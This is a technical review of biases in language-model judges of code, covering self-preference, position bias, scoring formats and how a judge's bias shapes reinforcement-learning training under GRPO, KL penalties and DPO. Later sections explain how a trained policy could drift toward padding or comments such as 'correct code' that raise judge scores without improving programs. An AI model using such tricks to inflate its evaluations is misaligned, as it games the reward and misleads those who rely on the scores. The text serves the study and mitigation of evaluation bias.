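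Studies disagree about whether larger models favour themselves more. In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested judges on general instructions, translation and factual questions, but not code. They took the win rate a judge gave its own answers and subtracted the win rate a panel of three other models gave those answers. On general instructions, this difference was 41.7 points for the smallest Qwen2.5 model (0.5 billion parameters) and 2.1 points for the 14-billion-parameter version. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that larger models favoured themselves more when they looked only at questions the judge had got wrong.

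The two results are compatible, as a formula from Roytburg and colleagues makes clear. Let a be the share of comparisons in which the judge's answer really is better, u the average vote it gives its own answer when that answer is worse, and m the average vote when it is better. The overall bias is then

bias = (1 − a) · u − a · (1 − m)

A weak model with a = 0.2, u = 0.4 and m = 0.6 has a bias of 0.24. A strong model with a = 0.8, u = 0.6 and m = 0.9 has a bias of only 0.04, even though it gives its own worse answers more credit than the weak model does. The strong model's answer is seldom the worse one, so such cases add little to its overall bias. When the strong model judges problems at the edge of its ability, u matters more than the overall bias.

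Most of this work used judges from 2024. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models, including several from late 2025, on 100 general prompts, only three of which were code. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer, and the researchers kept pairs of answers whose scores differed by at most 0.25 on a ten-point scale. They showed each pair to the judge in both orders and measured how often it chose its own answer both times. They then subtracted how often it chose a given answer both times when other models had written the pair.

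Eight models significantly favoured themselves and nine significantly favoured others. The values ran from +0.31 for LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, to −0.23 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. If models generally preferred their own work, the split would not be so even. The measure doesn't fully separate self-preference from taste, because a judge that likes a certain style in anyone's answers, and also writes in that style, would still get a positive value.

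### Telling a judge that it wrote the code

Zhao and colleagues tested the effect of labeling code as the judge's own, not of actual authorship. They added a note saying that the first candidate was "generated by your own model family in a prior run" and that the second came from a different system. Qwen3-4B's judging accuracy on the code-writing task hardly changed, going from 67.5% to 67.4% when the first program was correct and from 75.4% to 73.9% when the second was. Averaged over both positions of the correct program, the judge chose the first program 46% of the time without the note and 47% with it.

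Qwen3-4B did respond to a different note, since calling the first program "refined" had raised that share to 56%. Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, which is much more easily swayed by notes, also barely reacted to the family label, which raised its share from 58% to 59%. A note attributing the first program to the well-known model AlphaCode2 raised it to 64%. These two small judges seem to be influenced somewhat by a model's reputation but hardly at all by whether it belongs to their own family.

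The CodeJudgeBench experiment doesn't show whether judges favour code they actually wrote, because both programs in each pair have the same author regardless of the labels. A judge could ignore the labels and still favour its own idioms in unlabelled code, without knowing that the code is its own. To test the effects of both labels and style, researchers would need to pair a program by the judge with an equally good one by another model, and show each pair with no labels, true labels and false labels. If the judge favours its own style, its preference should follow the real author even when the labels are swapped.

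### Reducing self-preference

The simplest remedy is to ask the judge to reason before it votes, but the evidence that this works is mixed. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that judges voted for their own wrong answers less often when they reasoned first, and that models trained to reason at length did best. The relative reduction was larger for code and mathematics than for factual questions. When Roytburg and colleagues compared judges' votes for their own wrong answers with their votes for other models' wrong answers, the benefit was inconsistent, and Qwen models seemed to favour themselves more after reasoning. Yang and colleagues, working almost entirely outside code, also found that reasoning sometimes raised the bias slightly.

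Reasoning can help a judge find bugs in everyone's code without making it more impartial, which would lower the first measure and leave the second unchanged. Fewer wrong votes would still help someone choosing between two patches, but the remaining favouritism matters more for someone ranking models.

Chen, Wang and colleagues reduced self-preference by having DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both answers in one style. The excess fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points for Llama 3.1 8B and from 3.3 to 1.4 for the 70-billion-parameter version. Training two different models on the same data also reduced self-preference. Both methods make the two sets of answers more alike, which removes familiar style and clues to authorship together, so we can't tell which of the two the judges were responding to. For code, the equivalent would be to reformat both programs and name their variables by a common scheme. The names would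 have to stay meaningful, because judges make more mistakes on code with random names.

Yang and colleagues instead had judges choose the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, with the majority deciding the winner. Across four models with a strong self-preference, the bias fell by 31.5% on average. It fell by 69.9% for LongCat-Flash-Chat, so it fell much less for the other three. The judges remained about as good as before at spotting clearly better answers. A code version could ask separately about correctness, edge cases and readability, but it would need its own test, since almost none of the study's prompts involved code.

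Chen, Wei and colleagues also recommend checking how well a model solves a type of problem before using it to judge solutions to that type. This leaves fewer problems on which the judge could favor its own failing program, but it doesn't make the judge fairer on those that remain. For types of problem the judge struggles with, they suggest sending its verdicts to human reviewers.

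## Order effects when two programs are compared

Position bias is a judge's tendency, when it compares two programs, to favour the one in a particular slot, first or second.

### How much a slot can matter

Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, describe position bias with a formula that they trace to a 1977 paper by the statisticians Davidson and Beaver. In simplified notation, the probability that a judge chooses the first program is

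P(first) = 1 / (1 + e^−(g + c))

where g is how much better the judge finds the first program than the second, and c is a constant for that judge. A positive c favours the first slot and a negative c the second. The table shows what happens when c is 0.5.

| Quality gap between the programs | Better program chosen when first | Better program chosen when second | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
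| 0.5 | 73% | 50% | 23 |
| 1 | 82% | 62% | 20 |
| 2 | 92% | 82% | 11 |
| 4 | 99% | 97% | 2 |

If the programs are equally good, the first one wins 62% of the time. The same constant bias toward the first program hardly matters when one program is clearly better, so it affects close pairs most. A judge can therefore look almost unbiased when tested on good programs against obviously broken ones, yet be unreliable when a team asks it to choose between two plausible patches.

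Suppose a team always shows its new model's program first, and that program wins 62% of comparisons. The new model may be better, or the models may be equal and the judge may favour the first slot. *BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) proves that judging each pair in both orders separates these explanations. The log-odds of choosing a given program are g + c when it comes first and g − c when it comes second, where g is the judge's preference for that program apart from position and c is its preference for the first slot. Half the sum of the two log-odds is therefore g, and half their difference is c. Judges usually return a verdict rather than a probability, so estimating c in practice takes many pairs.

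### Order effects on code

On CodeJudgeBench, Jiang and colleagues found that switching whether the correct program came first or second changed a judge's accuracy by up to 14%. If that means percentage points, the judge with the largest change picked its favoured position 57% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and RM-R1 32B favoured the second position in all three tasks. The direction of Qwen3-32B's bias varied by task. It was more accurate with the correct program first when judging newly written code, but with the correct program second when judging repairs.

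Gemini 2.5 Pro was the least affected and also the most accurate judge, at 82%. The two results may be connected, because under the formula, a judge that finds a large gap between two programs will rarely change its choice when their order is swapped, even if its c is no smaller than another judge's.

Zhao and colleagues used the same pairs, and their results without notes attached show how the effect varies with difficulty. CodeJudgeBench labels each pair's difficulty by how many strong judges got it right. The table covers the code-writing task.

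| Judge | Pairs | Accuracy, correct program first | Accuracy, correct program second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Easy | 91.2% | 91.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | Medium | 70.3% | 78.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | Hard | 39.9% | 52.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | All | 67.5% | 75.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | Easy | 63.0% | 51.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | Medium | 64.3% | 46.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | Hard | 57.0% | 36.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | All | 61.0% | 44.3% |

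Qwen3-4B favoured the second slot, and the difference in accuracy between the two orders grew from almost nothing on easy pairs to 12 points on hard ones, as the formula predicts. It also favoured the second slot in repair, with accuracies of 74.4% and 79.8%, and in writing tests, with 58.4% and 71.1%. Some of the difference may arise because the model gave usable verdicts on different pairs in each order.

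Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, from the same developer, favoured the first slot, and its results fit the formula less well. Its accuracy was close to chance at every level of difficulty, so a fixed c should have produced about the same difference throughout. Instead, the difference rose from 12 points to 20, so the slot seems to influence this judge more as the problems get harder.

### What inconsistent verdicts measure

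Mittal and colleagues also showed their judges each pair in both orders and report two accuracies. For order-consistent accuracy, they discard the pairs on which the judge changed its choice when the order was swapped, and count how often the remaining verdicts match the developer's. Overall accuracy evidently counts the discarded pairs as wrong, because several judges score far below the 50% that guessing would give. If so, dividing overall accuracy by order-consistent accuracy gives the share of pairs on which the judge gave a usable and consistent verdict, shown in the last column below.

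| Judge | Setting | Order-consistent accuracy | Overall accuracy | Pairs with a consistent verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Completions | 62.7% | 54.2% | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Completions | 68.1% | 55.6% | 82% |
| GPT-5 | Edits | 53.4% | 40.8% | 76% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Completions | 65.7% | 41.0% | 62% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Chat | 66.8% | 27.8% | 42% |
| Atla Selene 1 Mini | Chat | 63.8% | 19.0% | 30% |

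Mittal and colleagues report a gap between the two accuracies of 8 to 24 points for general-purpose models and 10 to 45 points for models trained as judges, such as Atla Selene. But their results also include a 39-point gap for Llama 3.1 70B, a general-purpose model. They conclude that much of the judges' error comes from sensitivity to order.

The gaps are weaker evidence of position bias than they look, because a judge can also reverse its verdict by chance. A judge that flipped a coin would be consistent on half of the pairs and right on half of those. Its accuracy would be 50% in a single order and 25% when it had to be right in both orders, a gap of 25 points without any preference for a slot. *Who Judges Matters* (2026), a study of panels of model judges, shows that a judge that picks the answer it prefers with probability p each time, independently of the order, reverses its verdict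 in 2p(1 − p) of cases, which is never more than 50%.

Random variation could therefore account for much of the gap for GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-R1. But it can't plausibly explain why Llama and Atla Selene were inconsistent on 58% and 70% of the chat pairs. Those two judges must often have chosen by position, unless many of their answers were unusable.

Even when judges picked the same program in both orders, they weren't very accurate. On edits, no judge matched the developer's choice in more than 56.1% of these pairs. Clear cases are probably overrepresented among them, so accuracy on these pairs overstates how well a judge would do on all pairs.

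### Judges from 2025 and 2026

A newer model can have more position bias than an older one. Norman and colleagues showed judges every MT-Bench pair in both orders and measured how far the first answer's share of wins was from 50%. The difference was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.4 for Claude Opus 4.6, 3.8 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 8.3 for GPT-5.4 and 19.2 for Qwen3 8B. GPT-4o, which is almost two years older than GPT-5.4, was less biased, at 4.5 points. But Norman and colleagues turned off the built-in reasoning of several models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the figures may not describe those models in normal use.

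They also counted how often verdicts changed after a swap. For the median judge, the rate rose from 9% on MT-Bench to 17% on JudgeBench, a harder set that includes mathematics and code. For GPT-4o-mini it rose from 13% to 38%. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were more consistent on JudgeBench. These two judges agreed with its labels about 96% of the time, so they could probably distinguish the better answer more easily there than among chat answers.

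Giving a judge the same prompt several times does not reveal position bias. Qwen3 8B had the strongest position bias in the study, but its reliability on repeated prompts was 0.992, where 1 is perfect, because it kept favoring the same position.

Results for one model version may not carry over to the next. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the second of two general answers over 60% of the time, though the order was random. Norman and colleagues found a bias of only 0.8 points for Sonnet 4 and 1.5 points for Sonnet 4.6. The data and prompts differed, so the models may differ less than these results suggest.

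### Judging every pair in both orders

Judging each pair in both orders can correct for order bias as well as detect it, but it doubles the number of judge calls. When the two verdicts disagree, one can drop the pair, call it a tie or average the two results. Averaging is the same as calling a tie if the judge only picks a winner, but it keeps more information if the judge returns probabilities or scores.

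These choices affect the results differently. The values in the table come from applying the formula to a pair with a quality gap of 2, assuming that the judge's two verdicts are independent.

| Judge's constant c | Better program wins, averaged over both orders | Pairs with a consistent verdict | Better program wins, consistent verdicts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 79% | 98% |
| 0.5 | 87% | 77% | 98% |
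| 2 | 74% | 50% | 98% |

Dropping inconsistent pairs removes c, because the odds that both verdicts favour the better program, rather than both favouring the worse one, are e^(g+c) × e^(g−c) = e^(2g). But it also makes the judge look more decisive than it is, with a win rate of 98% instead of 88%. If the judge is strongly biased, this discards half of the pairs, and in a mixed set the discarded pairs will mostly be close ones.

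Averaging keeps every pair and still favours the better program, but it pulls the win rate towards 50%. Cai and colleagues therefore distinguish an averaged preference from one with the bias removed, and *Who Judges Matters* notes the same weakening when reversed pairs count as zero. This weakening matters most when comparing margins across judges, because a larger c makes a judge's margins look smaller.

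Cai and colleagues instead estimate c and subtract it, which in principle doesn't require both orders for every pair. Suppose a judge compares models A, B and C, always showing the earlier letter first. If order had no effect, the log-odds for A over B plus those for B over C should equal those for A over C. Any excess is c. In their tests on general answers, this method stayed accurate when nearly all comparisons used a single order, while methods that ignored order got worse. It assumes that c is the same for every pair, which the results for Qwen2.5-Coder-3B call into question.

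Judging each pair once in a random order is the remedy that takes the least compute. On average, it gives the same win rate as judging both orders and averaging, with more noise. This is enough for ranking models over many tasks, but it can't show which verdicts depended on the order. Someone choosing between two patches needs to know that, since a reversed verdict is a good reason to run more tests or ask a reviewer. Always showing the same side first is the worst choice, because it biases that side's win rate, or its reward in training.

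When a judge compares two programs using a rubric, a developer can drop only the criteria whose verdicts change with the order, instead of the whole pair. *CriterAlign* (2026), a method for predicting which code people prefer, has a judge compare two answers on many criteria in both orders. Before filtering, 44.4% of the verdicts on individual criteria favoured the first answer and 31.5% favoured the second. The method then removes the verdicts that depend on the order. The paper reports that these are about 34% of the total, but its counts before and after filtering imply 26%. Most pairs can still be decided on the remaining criteria.

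### Scoring one program at a time

Pointwise scoring, in which the judge scores each program separately, avoids order effects but often gives both programs the same score. Jiang and colleagues had ten open models score each program in the code-writing pairs from one to five. The two programs tied in 37% to 60% of the pairs, depending on the judge, and in about half on average.

| Judge | Correct program scored higher | Wrong program scored higher | Tie | Accuracy if a coin breaks ties | Pairwise accuracy |
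|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 46.1% | 7.3% | 46.6% | 69.4% | 76.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 45.5% | 7.6% | 46.9% | 68.9% | 72.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 39.5% | 11.4% | 49.2% | 64.1% | 74.9% |
| DeepCoder-14B | 27.1% | 16.6% | 56.3% | 55.2% | 65.9% |

All ten judges were less accurate when they scored each program separately, even with ties broken at random, than when they compared two programs. Jiang and colleagues averaged pairwise accuracy over both orders, so comparison helps the judges despite the order effect.

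Ties can be useful, though, because they show where QwQ had no clear preference. When it gave the two programs different scores, it ranked them correctly 86% of the time. A pairwise judge that must name a winner can't report a tie, and Zhang and colleagues prove that forced choices can't reveal how often a judge considers two answers equal. The pairs that tie under pointwise scoring may often be the ones whose pairwise verdict depends on which program comes first, but Jiang and colleagues don't report the overlap.

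A pointwise prompt can also have an order effect if it includes a rubric. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, rearranged the list of possible scores so that each score appeared equally often in each position. On a five-point scale, an unbiased judge would then choose each position 20% of the time. When scoring summaries, GPT-OSS-20B chose the first position 27.8% of the time and Gemma 3 27B chose the last 31.4% of the time, while GPT-OSS-120B stayed close to 20%. When a prompt asked for scores on several criteria, the order of the criteria also changed the scores.

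Xu and colleagues found that changing only the order of the rubric changed which of several candidates ranked first on 15% to 41% of prompts. They tested stories, summaries and general questions, so the effect on code could be larger or smaller. Averaging over a few random orders removed most of the resulting error, and three orders gave about two-thirds of the improvement that ten did.

### More than two candidates

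Coding agents often produce several patches for one task. Scoring five patches individually takes five calls, but comparing every pair in both orders takes 20. Jiang and colleagues tested judges on sets of programs for the same task, where a correct program had to beat every incorrect one. AceReason-Nemotron-14B and Qwen3-14B were about equally accurate on single pairs, at 72.9% and 72.4%. But on sets of programs written by Gemini 2.5 Pro, AceReason picked the correct program in only 29.9% of cases, and Qwen in 37.2%.

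Jiang and colleagues think AceReason's position bias is the likely reason, though they didn't test this directly. This explanation is plausible because a single loss eliminates a correct program. A judge that favors one position can get one comparison wrong on each of many problems, and so eliminate correct programs on more problems than a judge whose errors come from misunderstanding a few.

Showing the judge all the candidates at once takes fewer calls but doesn't remove the order effect. In *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026), models chose from up to 160 options in tasks outside coding, and most models mainly picked options near the start of the list. They did this even when the numbering was reversed, so they were responding to the order rather than to low numbers.

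In *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking*, Bito, Ren and He (2026) found that when models ranked lists of recommended items, changing the input order could reverse which of two items ranked higher. Making each position equally likely to rank well on average did not make the rankings consistent, because a model could still put A above B in one order and B above A in another. When a judge ranks a set of patches, it is therefore safer to shuffle the list several times and check whether the same patch keeps winning.

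## How a biased score changes the model being trained

In reinforcement learning, the judge's score serves as a reward, and the training algorithm changes the weights of the model being trained so that it becomes more likely to write programs like the high-scoring ones. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three sources of reward: trained reward models, rules such as passing the tests, and language models used directly as judges. A developer can also add rewards from different sources together.

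When a model is trained on a judge's scores, the judge's bias can affect every update, and each update changes the programs that the judge scores next. On a leaderboard, the same bias gives the model the wrong rank but doesn't change the model itself.

### One term for quality and one for the feature

We can write the judge's score for a program y as

s(y) = q(y) + β f(y) + ε

where q(y) is the score that the program deserves, f(y) is the amount of some surface feature, such as the number of comment lines, and ε is random noise. The judge's undeserved bonus for each unit of the feature is β, and any credit that a useful comment deserves belongs to q.

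Training tries to raise the average score, J = Σ π(y) s(y), where π(y) is the probability that the policy writes program y. The weights affect J only through π. Since ∇π(y) = π(y) ∇ log π(y), the direction in which the weights should change is

∇J = E[s(y) ∇ log π(y)]

where E is an average over the policy's own programs. Substituting the three parts of the score gives

∇J = ∇E[q(y)] + β ∇E[f(y)]

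The first term raises average quality, and the second raises the average number of comment lines in proportion to β. The noise adds no term because it averages out, provided it doesn't depend on what the policy wrote. The derivation doesn't assume that the policy has any representation of the judge or its biases.

A small idealised update shows what determines the speed of the change. Suppose that training multiplies the probability of each program by 1 + η(s(y) − s̄), where s̄ is the average score and η is a small step size. The average number of comment lines then changes by

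η [β Var(f) + Cov(q, f)]

The variance, Var(f), measures how much the policy's programs differ in their number of comment lines. The covariance, Cov(q, f), is positive if the better programs tend to have more comment lines and negative if they tend to have fewer.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) derives a more general version. The average level of any output property changes by the covariance between that property and the ratio of each output's new probability to its old one. This is the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how natural selection changes the average value of a trait.

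The equation implies that a feature can spread even when the reward ignores it, as long as it tends to accompany something the reward favours. Soubki and colleagues trained a half-billion-parameter Qwen model on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt suggested an answer, but the reward depended only on whether the model's own answer was correct. The model ended up following almost every wrong suggestion in the evaluation when the training suggestions were right at least half of the time, but not when they were right 25% of the time or less. The equation's estimate of the total change was within 0.033 of the measured change in every condition.

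The reward in that experiment had no bias, so the experiment tests the covariance term but not the bonus. Using the equation requires the policy's probabilities before and after each update, so it can account for a change but can't forecast a whole training run. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) addresses the same question with a framework called Trait Selection Decomposition, which measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. Separating the judge's bonus from quality is a simple case of this approach.

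### Five premises

The argument that a judge's bias will change the policy depends on five premises:

- The preference is causal, so adding the feature to a program raises its score.
- The policy's programs for the same task differ in the feature.
- The policy can control the feature.
- The feature costs less in quality than it earns in bonus.
- No other part of the training objective holds the feature back.

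If all of them are true, training will increase the feature although the criterion doesn't warrant it. There are reasonable objections to each.

The arithmetic experiment shows that a feature can spread even when the reward does not directly favor it. If documented programs happen to pass their tests more often, the policy may learn to write docstrings even when the tests are the only reward. An increase in comments during training therefore does not prove that the judge is biased. The effects of correlation and bias should differ late in training. Once nearly every program is correct, the feature's covariance with quality is close to zero and should no longer make the feature more common, whereas a judge's bonus for the feature still would. In another experiment, Soubki and colleagues tracked 15 internal features of a two-billion-parameter model as it trained on arithmetic word problems.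 The features correlated with reward at the start moved for about three to five steps and then levelled off, while accuracy continued to improve.

A feature that raises a judge's score in one setting may not raise it in another. Judges have scored programs padded with functions from unrelated contest problems, but a model being trained might pad its code differently, and that padding might raise the score by a different amount or not at all.

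A judge's preference for a feature affects training only if the policy's programs differ in that feature, because the bonus term is multiplied by Var(f). If every program for a task has the same number of comments, the judge's preference for comments has no effect. In a simulation by Soubki and colleagues with 512 prompts and 16 possible outputs for each, a trait that no output showed could not spread, whatever its correlation with reward. This limit matters little for comments and length, since sampled programs usually differ in both. It matters more for unusual features, such as a comment that vouches for the code, which may appear in none of the samples.

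A feature's starting frequency also affects how fast it grows. If the policy has a separate logit for each program, the gradient of the expected score with respect to that logit is π(y)(s(y) − s̄), where π(y) is the program's probability, s(y) is its score, and s̄ is the policy's average score. A common feature therefore grows faster than a rare one with the same above-average score. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* calls this kind of pattern "rich-get-richer dynamics".

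A policy can control how familiar its code looks to the judge, even though it can't observe this. Training only has to make some of the policy's outputs more likely than others, and it can do that without the policy representing the reason. The policy doesn't control things that other software decides, such as the order of two programs in the judge's prompt or the harness in which the policy works.

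Whether training favors a feature can change as the policy improves. Suppose that half of the policy's programs pass, that the number of comment lines has a standard deviation of 5, and that the judge gives 1 for passing and 0 for failing, plus 0.01 points per comment line. The covariance between comment lines and score is then the sum of a bonus term and a quality term. The bonus term is 0.01 × 25 = 0.25. If programs with more comments fail more often, with a correlation of −0.2 between comments and passing, the quality term is −0.2 × 0.5 × 5 = −0.5. The sum is negative, so the policy will write fewer comments despite the bonus. When 98% of programs pass, the same correlation gives a quality term of only −0.14, and the policy starts to write more comments. A bias could therefore look harmless in a short training run that ends before the bias takes effect.

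Some part of the training objective usually opposes a feature that the judge favors, but the strength of that opposition varies. Tests penalize padding that breaks the program, but comments don't affect their results. Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, proves that training on automatically checkable rewards permits unlimited drift in the language that models use when they reason, and that any limit on the drift also limits the expected reward. The proof covers reasoning text, not code. When the judge is biased, a lower reward is also less worrying than it sounds, because part of the lost reward was undeserved.

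### Four correct programs

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is one of the two methods that dominate current training, according to Yang and colleagues' survey. The policy writes a group of programs for one task, and the advantage of program i is

Aᵢ = (sᵢ − s̄) / σ

where s̄ is the group's average score and σ its standard deviation. In practice σ has a tiny constant added to it to avoid division by zero. A positive advantage makes the program more likely and a negative one makes it less likely.

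Suppose the policy writes four correct, equally good versions of `merge_ranges` with 0, 5, 10 and 15 comment lines. The judge adds 0.01 points per comment line, so the bonuses are 0, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15. Subtracting their mean (0.075) and dividing by their standard deviation (about 0.056) gives advantages of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34.

In a group of equally good programs scored without noise, making the bonus ten times smaller shrinks both the distances from the mean and the standard deviation by a factor of ten, so the advantages stay the same. They depend on the direction of the bias and the relative amounts of the feature in the programs, but not on the size of the bias.

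The size of the bias matters again when programs differ in quality or scores are noisy. The noisy rows in the table give the average advantage when each score also includes normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. In the last two rows, a passing program earns one point and the programs with 5 and 15 comment lines fail.

| Group | Bonus per line | 0 lines | 5 lines | 10 lines | 15 lines |
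|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal quality, no noise | 0.01 | −1.34 | −0.45 | 0.45 | 1.34 |
| Equal quality, no noise | 0.001 | −1.34 | −0.45 | 0.45 | 1.34 |
| Equal quality, noise | 0.01 | −1.09 | −0.36 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Equal quality, noise | 0.001 | −0.16 | −0.05 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Two pass, two fail | 0.01 | 0.89 | −1.10 | 1.10 | −0.89 |
| Two pass, two fail | 0.001 | 0.99 | −1.01 | 1.01 | −0.99 |

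When two programs pass and two fail, the most heavily commented program gets a negative advantage because it fails. The bonus still gives the passing program with comments a slightly larger advantage than the one without. But at 0.01 points a line, each comment line adds only about 0.02 to the advantage, compared with 0.18 in the group of equals.

Noise hides a small bonus in any single group but doesn't remove it. With a bonus of 0.001, the 15-line program has an average advantage of 0.16, while its advantage in a particular group is typically about 1 in either direction. Over many groups, the noise partly cancels and the bonus accumulates. If every group were like this one, the total bonus would match the typical total noise after about 40 groups and be about six times as large after 1,600. Even the small arithmetic runs by Soubki and colleagues used 1,600 groups each. A judge that gives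 whole-number scores behaves much like a noisy one, because a tiny preference can only slightly raise the chance of the next higher score.

As the policy improves, groups in which every program passes the tests become more common. If tests are the only reward, all the programs in such a group get the same reward, and their advantages are zero. Adding a judge to separate the passing programs gives the policy something more to learn from, but the judge's score is then the only part of the reward that varies within the group. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so even small differences in that score can produce large advantages. If the programs differ mostly in style, the updates will mainly affect how the policy styles its code.

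Giving the judge's score a small weight doesn't prevent its bias from affecting the model being trained. In *Process Supervision-Guided Policy Optimization for Code Generation*, Dai, Wu and colleagues (2024) combined a test reward with scores from a model that rates each line of code. They gave the line scores a weight of 0.25 when the program failed its tests and 0.025 when it passed. They trained with PPO, which doesn't divide by the spread of scores among programs written for the same task. GRPO does, so the smaller weight would cancel out whenever all the programs in a group passed.

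### How far a KL penalty lets the policy go

A KL penalty is the usual brake on such changes. The objective of Dai and colleagues includes one, and in general form it is

E[s(y)] − τ KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π_ref is the model that training started from and τ sets the strength of the penalty. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model.

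We can find the best possible policy by defining

π*(y) = π_ref(y) e^(s(y)/τ) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The objective then equals τ log Z − τ KL(π ‖ π*). A divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the maximum is at π = π*.

If two programs are equally good but one has Δf more comment lines, training to this optimum multiplies the odds that the model writes the commented one rather than the plain one by e^(βΔf/τ). With a bonus β of 0.02 per line, ten extra lines and a τ of 0.05, the exponent is 4 and the odds rise by a factor of about 55. If the starting model wrote the commented version once for every ten times it wrote the plain one, after training it would write the commented version about 5.5 times as often as the plain one. To cancel the effect, the plain program's unbiased score would have to be 0.2 points higher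 than the commented one's.

The increase in comment lines also depends on how much their number, f, varies across the starting model's outputs. If f is roughly normally distributed, its average at the optimum rises by about β Var(f)/τ. With β/τ = 0.4, a standard deviation of 5 lines gives an increase of 10 lines, and a standard deviation of 2 lines gives an increase of 1.6.

Doubling τ to 0.1 reduces the factor of 55 to about 7. It also reduces the shift towards better code by the same proportion, because 0.2 points of deserved credit and 0.2 points of bonus have the same effect under a KL penalty.

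GRPO also weakens the penalty relative to the scores, because it divides the scores by their standard deviation when computing advantages but leaves the penalty unchanged. In the group of four equals, with a bonus of 0.02 a line, the standard deviation is about 0.11, so the bonus counts about nine times as much against the penalty as it does in the formula above. Real training runs stop before they reach the optimum, so the formula predicts only the direction in which a run moves.

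### Preference pairs

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on pairs of outputs, each with a winner w and a loser l, and needs no separate reward. For each pair it computes

m = τ [log(π(w)/π_ref(w)) − log(π(l)/π_ref(l))]

and minimises log(1 + e^−m). Lowering this loss makes the winner more likely relative to the loser than it was in the starting model.

When a judge chooses the better program in each training pair, its bias affects the labels. Suppose the log-odds of the judge choosing one program over another are Δq + βΔf, the difference in quality plus the bonus for the difference in comments. With enough such pairs, the optimum has the same form as before, and the policy's odds of writing the first program rather than the second are multiplied by e^((Δq + βΔf)/τ). If the programs are equally good and ten extra comment lines add 1 to the log-odds, the judge picks the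 commented program 73% of the time. With a τ of 0.25, the policy's odds of writing the commented program rather than the other rise by a factor of about 55.

The label records which program won but not by how much. If a developer pairs the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring of the four equally good programs above, the winner has 15 comment lines and the loser has none, whether the bonus is 0.01 or 0.001 a line. GRPO's division by the spread has the same effect. If the judge picks the commented program every time, the loss on that pair keeps falling as m grows, so no finite change in the odds minimizes it. In practice, only the length of training and the other pairs limit the change.

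DPO often uses a fixed set of pairs, sometimes written by other models. The judge's bias toward a feature can then affect training when the two programs in a pair differ in that feature, even if the policy's current samples do not. For example, a policy that never writes docstrings can still learn to write them from pairs in which only the winner has one.

### Length and comments

Length and comments can satisfy all five premises. The policy controls both, its samples differ in both, and comments rarely affect whether a program works. But preferences vary between judges. The judges discussed earlier disagreed about padding, so training against different judges should push length in different directions.

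Padding can also raise the scores of incorrect programs more than those of correct ones, as it did with Gemini 2.0 Flash as the judge. A policy that pads would then gain less reward from fixing its bugs than one that doesn't pad.

Training can lengthen a model's outputs even without a judge, so longer outputs alone don't show that the judge caused the increase. Kadam cites work by Liu and colleagues on an optimisation bias in GRPO that lengthens responses, especially incorrect ones, when the reward can be checked automatically. The original form of GRPO averages each update over the tokens of a response, so a long failure receives a smaller penalty per token than a short one. Kadam knows of no direct measurement of whether longer reasoning leads to longer code.

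Among comments, the words "correct code" seem the most dangerous in theory. They had a large effect on judges that gave yes-or-no verdicts, they are easy to write, and they won't make any test fail. A policy may never write them unprompted, which would leave training no variation to act on, but one occurrence can be enough for training to start reinforcing them. If only one program in a group of G otherwise equal programs earns a bonus, its advantage is √(G − 1), which is about 2.6 in a group of eight and 3.9 in a group of sixteen. Ordinary comments vary in every group, but the most direct test, with a checklist judge, found almost no bonus for them.

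### Style and self-preference

If a judge's style bias shifts every score in a group by the same amount, the shift cancels when those scores are compared with each other, just as it does when a judge picks among one model's patches. A bias that distorts a leaderboard may therefore have no effect on training.

A judge's bias towards a style doesn't cancel when the style varies among the programs being compared. Suppose two of four equally good programs use a structure that the judge scores 0.02 higher. After normalisation within the group, those two have advantages of +1 and the other two have −1, so the policy will shift towards that structure. A constant offset in favour of one model also matters when a preference pair contains programs by two different models. The judge will tend to label the favoured model's program as the winner, and the policy will learn whatever distinguishes that model's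 code.

Self-preference works the same way, and its effect depends on how the judge and the policy are related. If they come from different model families, the policy's samples that most resemble the judge's own code score higher, so the policy drifts towards the judge's style. If the judge is the policy's starting model or a close relative, it already favours the policy's usual style. Unusual solutions then score lower than they deserve, which would reinforce that style and reduce variety.

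Training may suffer more when the policy and the judge make the same errors than when they favor the same style. If both misread the `merge_ranges` task in the same way, the policy will often write `<` where the program needs `<=`, and the reward won't penalize the error. In the formula, the judge's mistake is an error in its estimate of q, so making the two models' styles more alike would not help.

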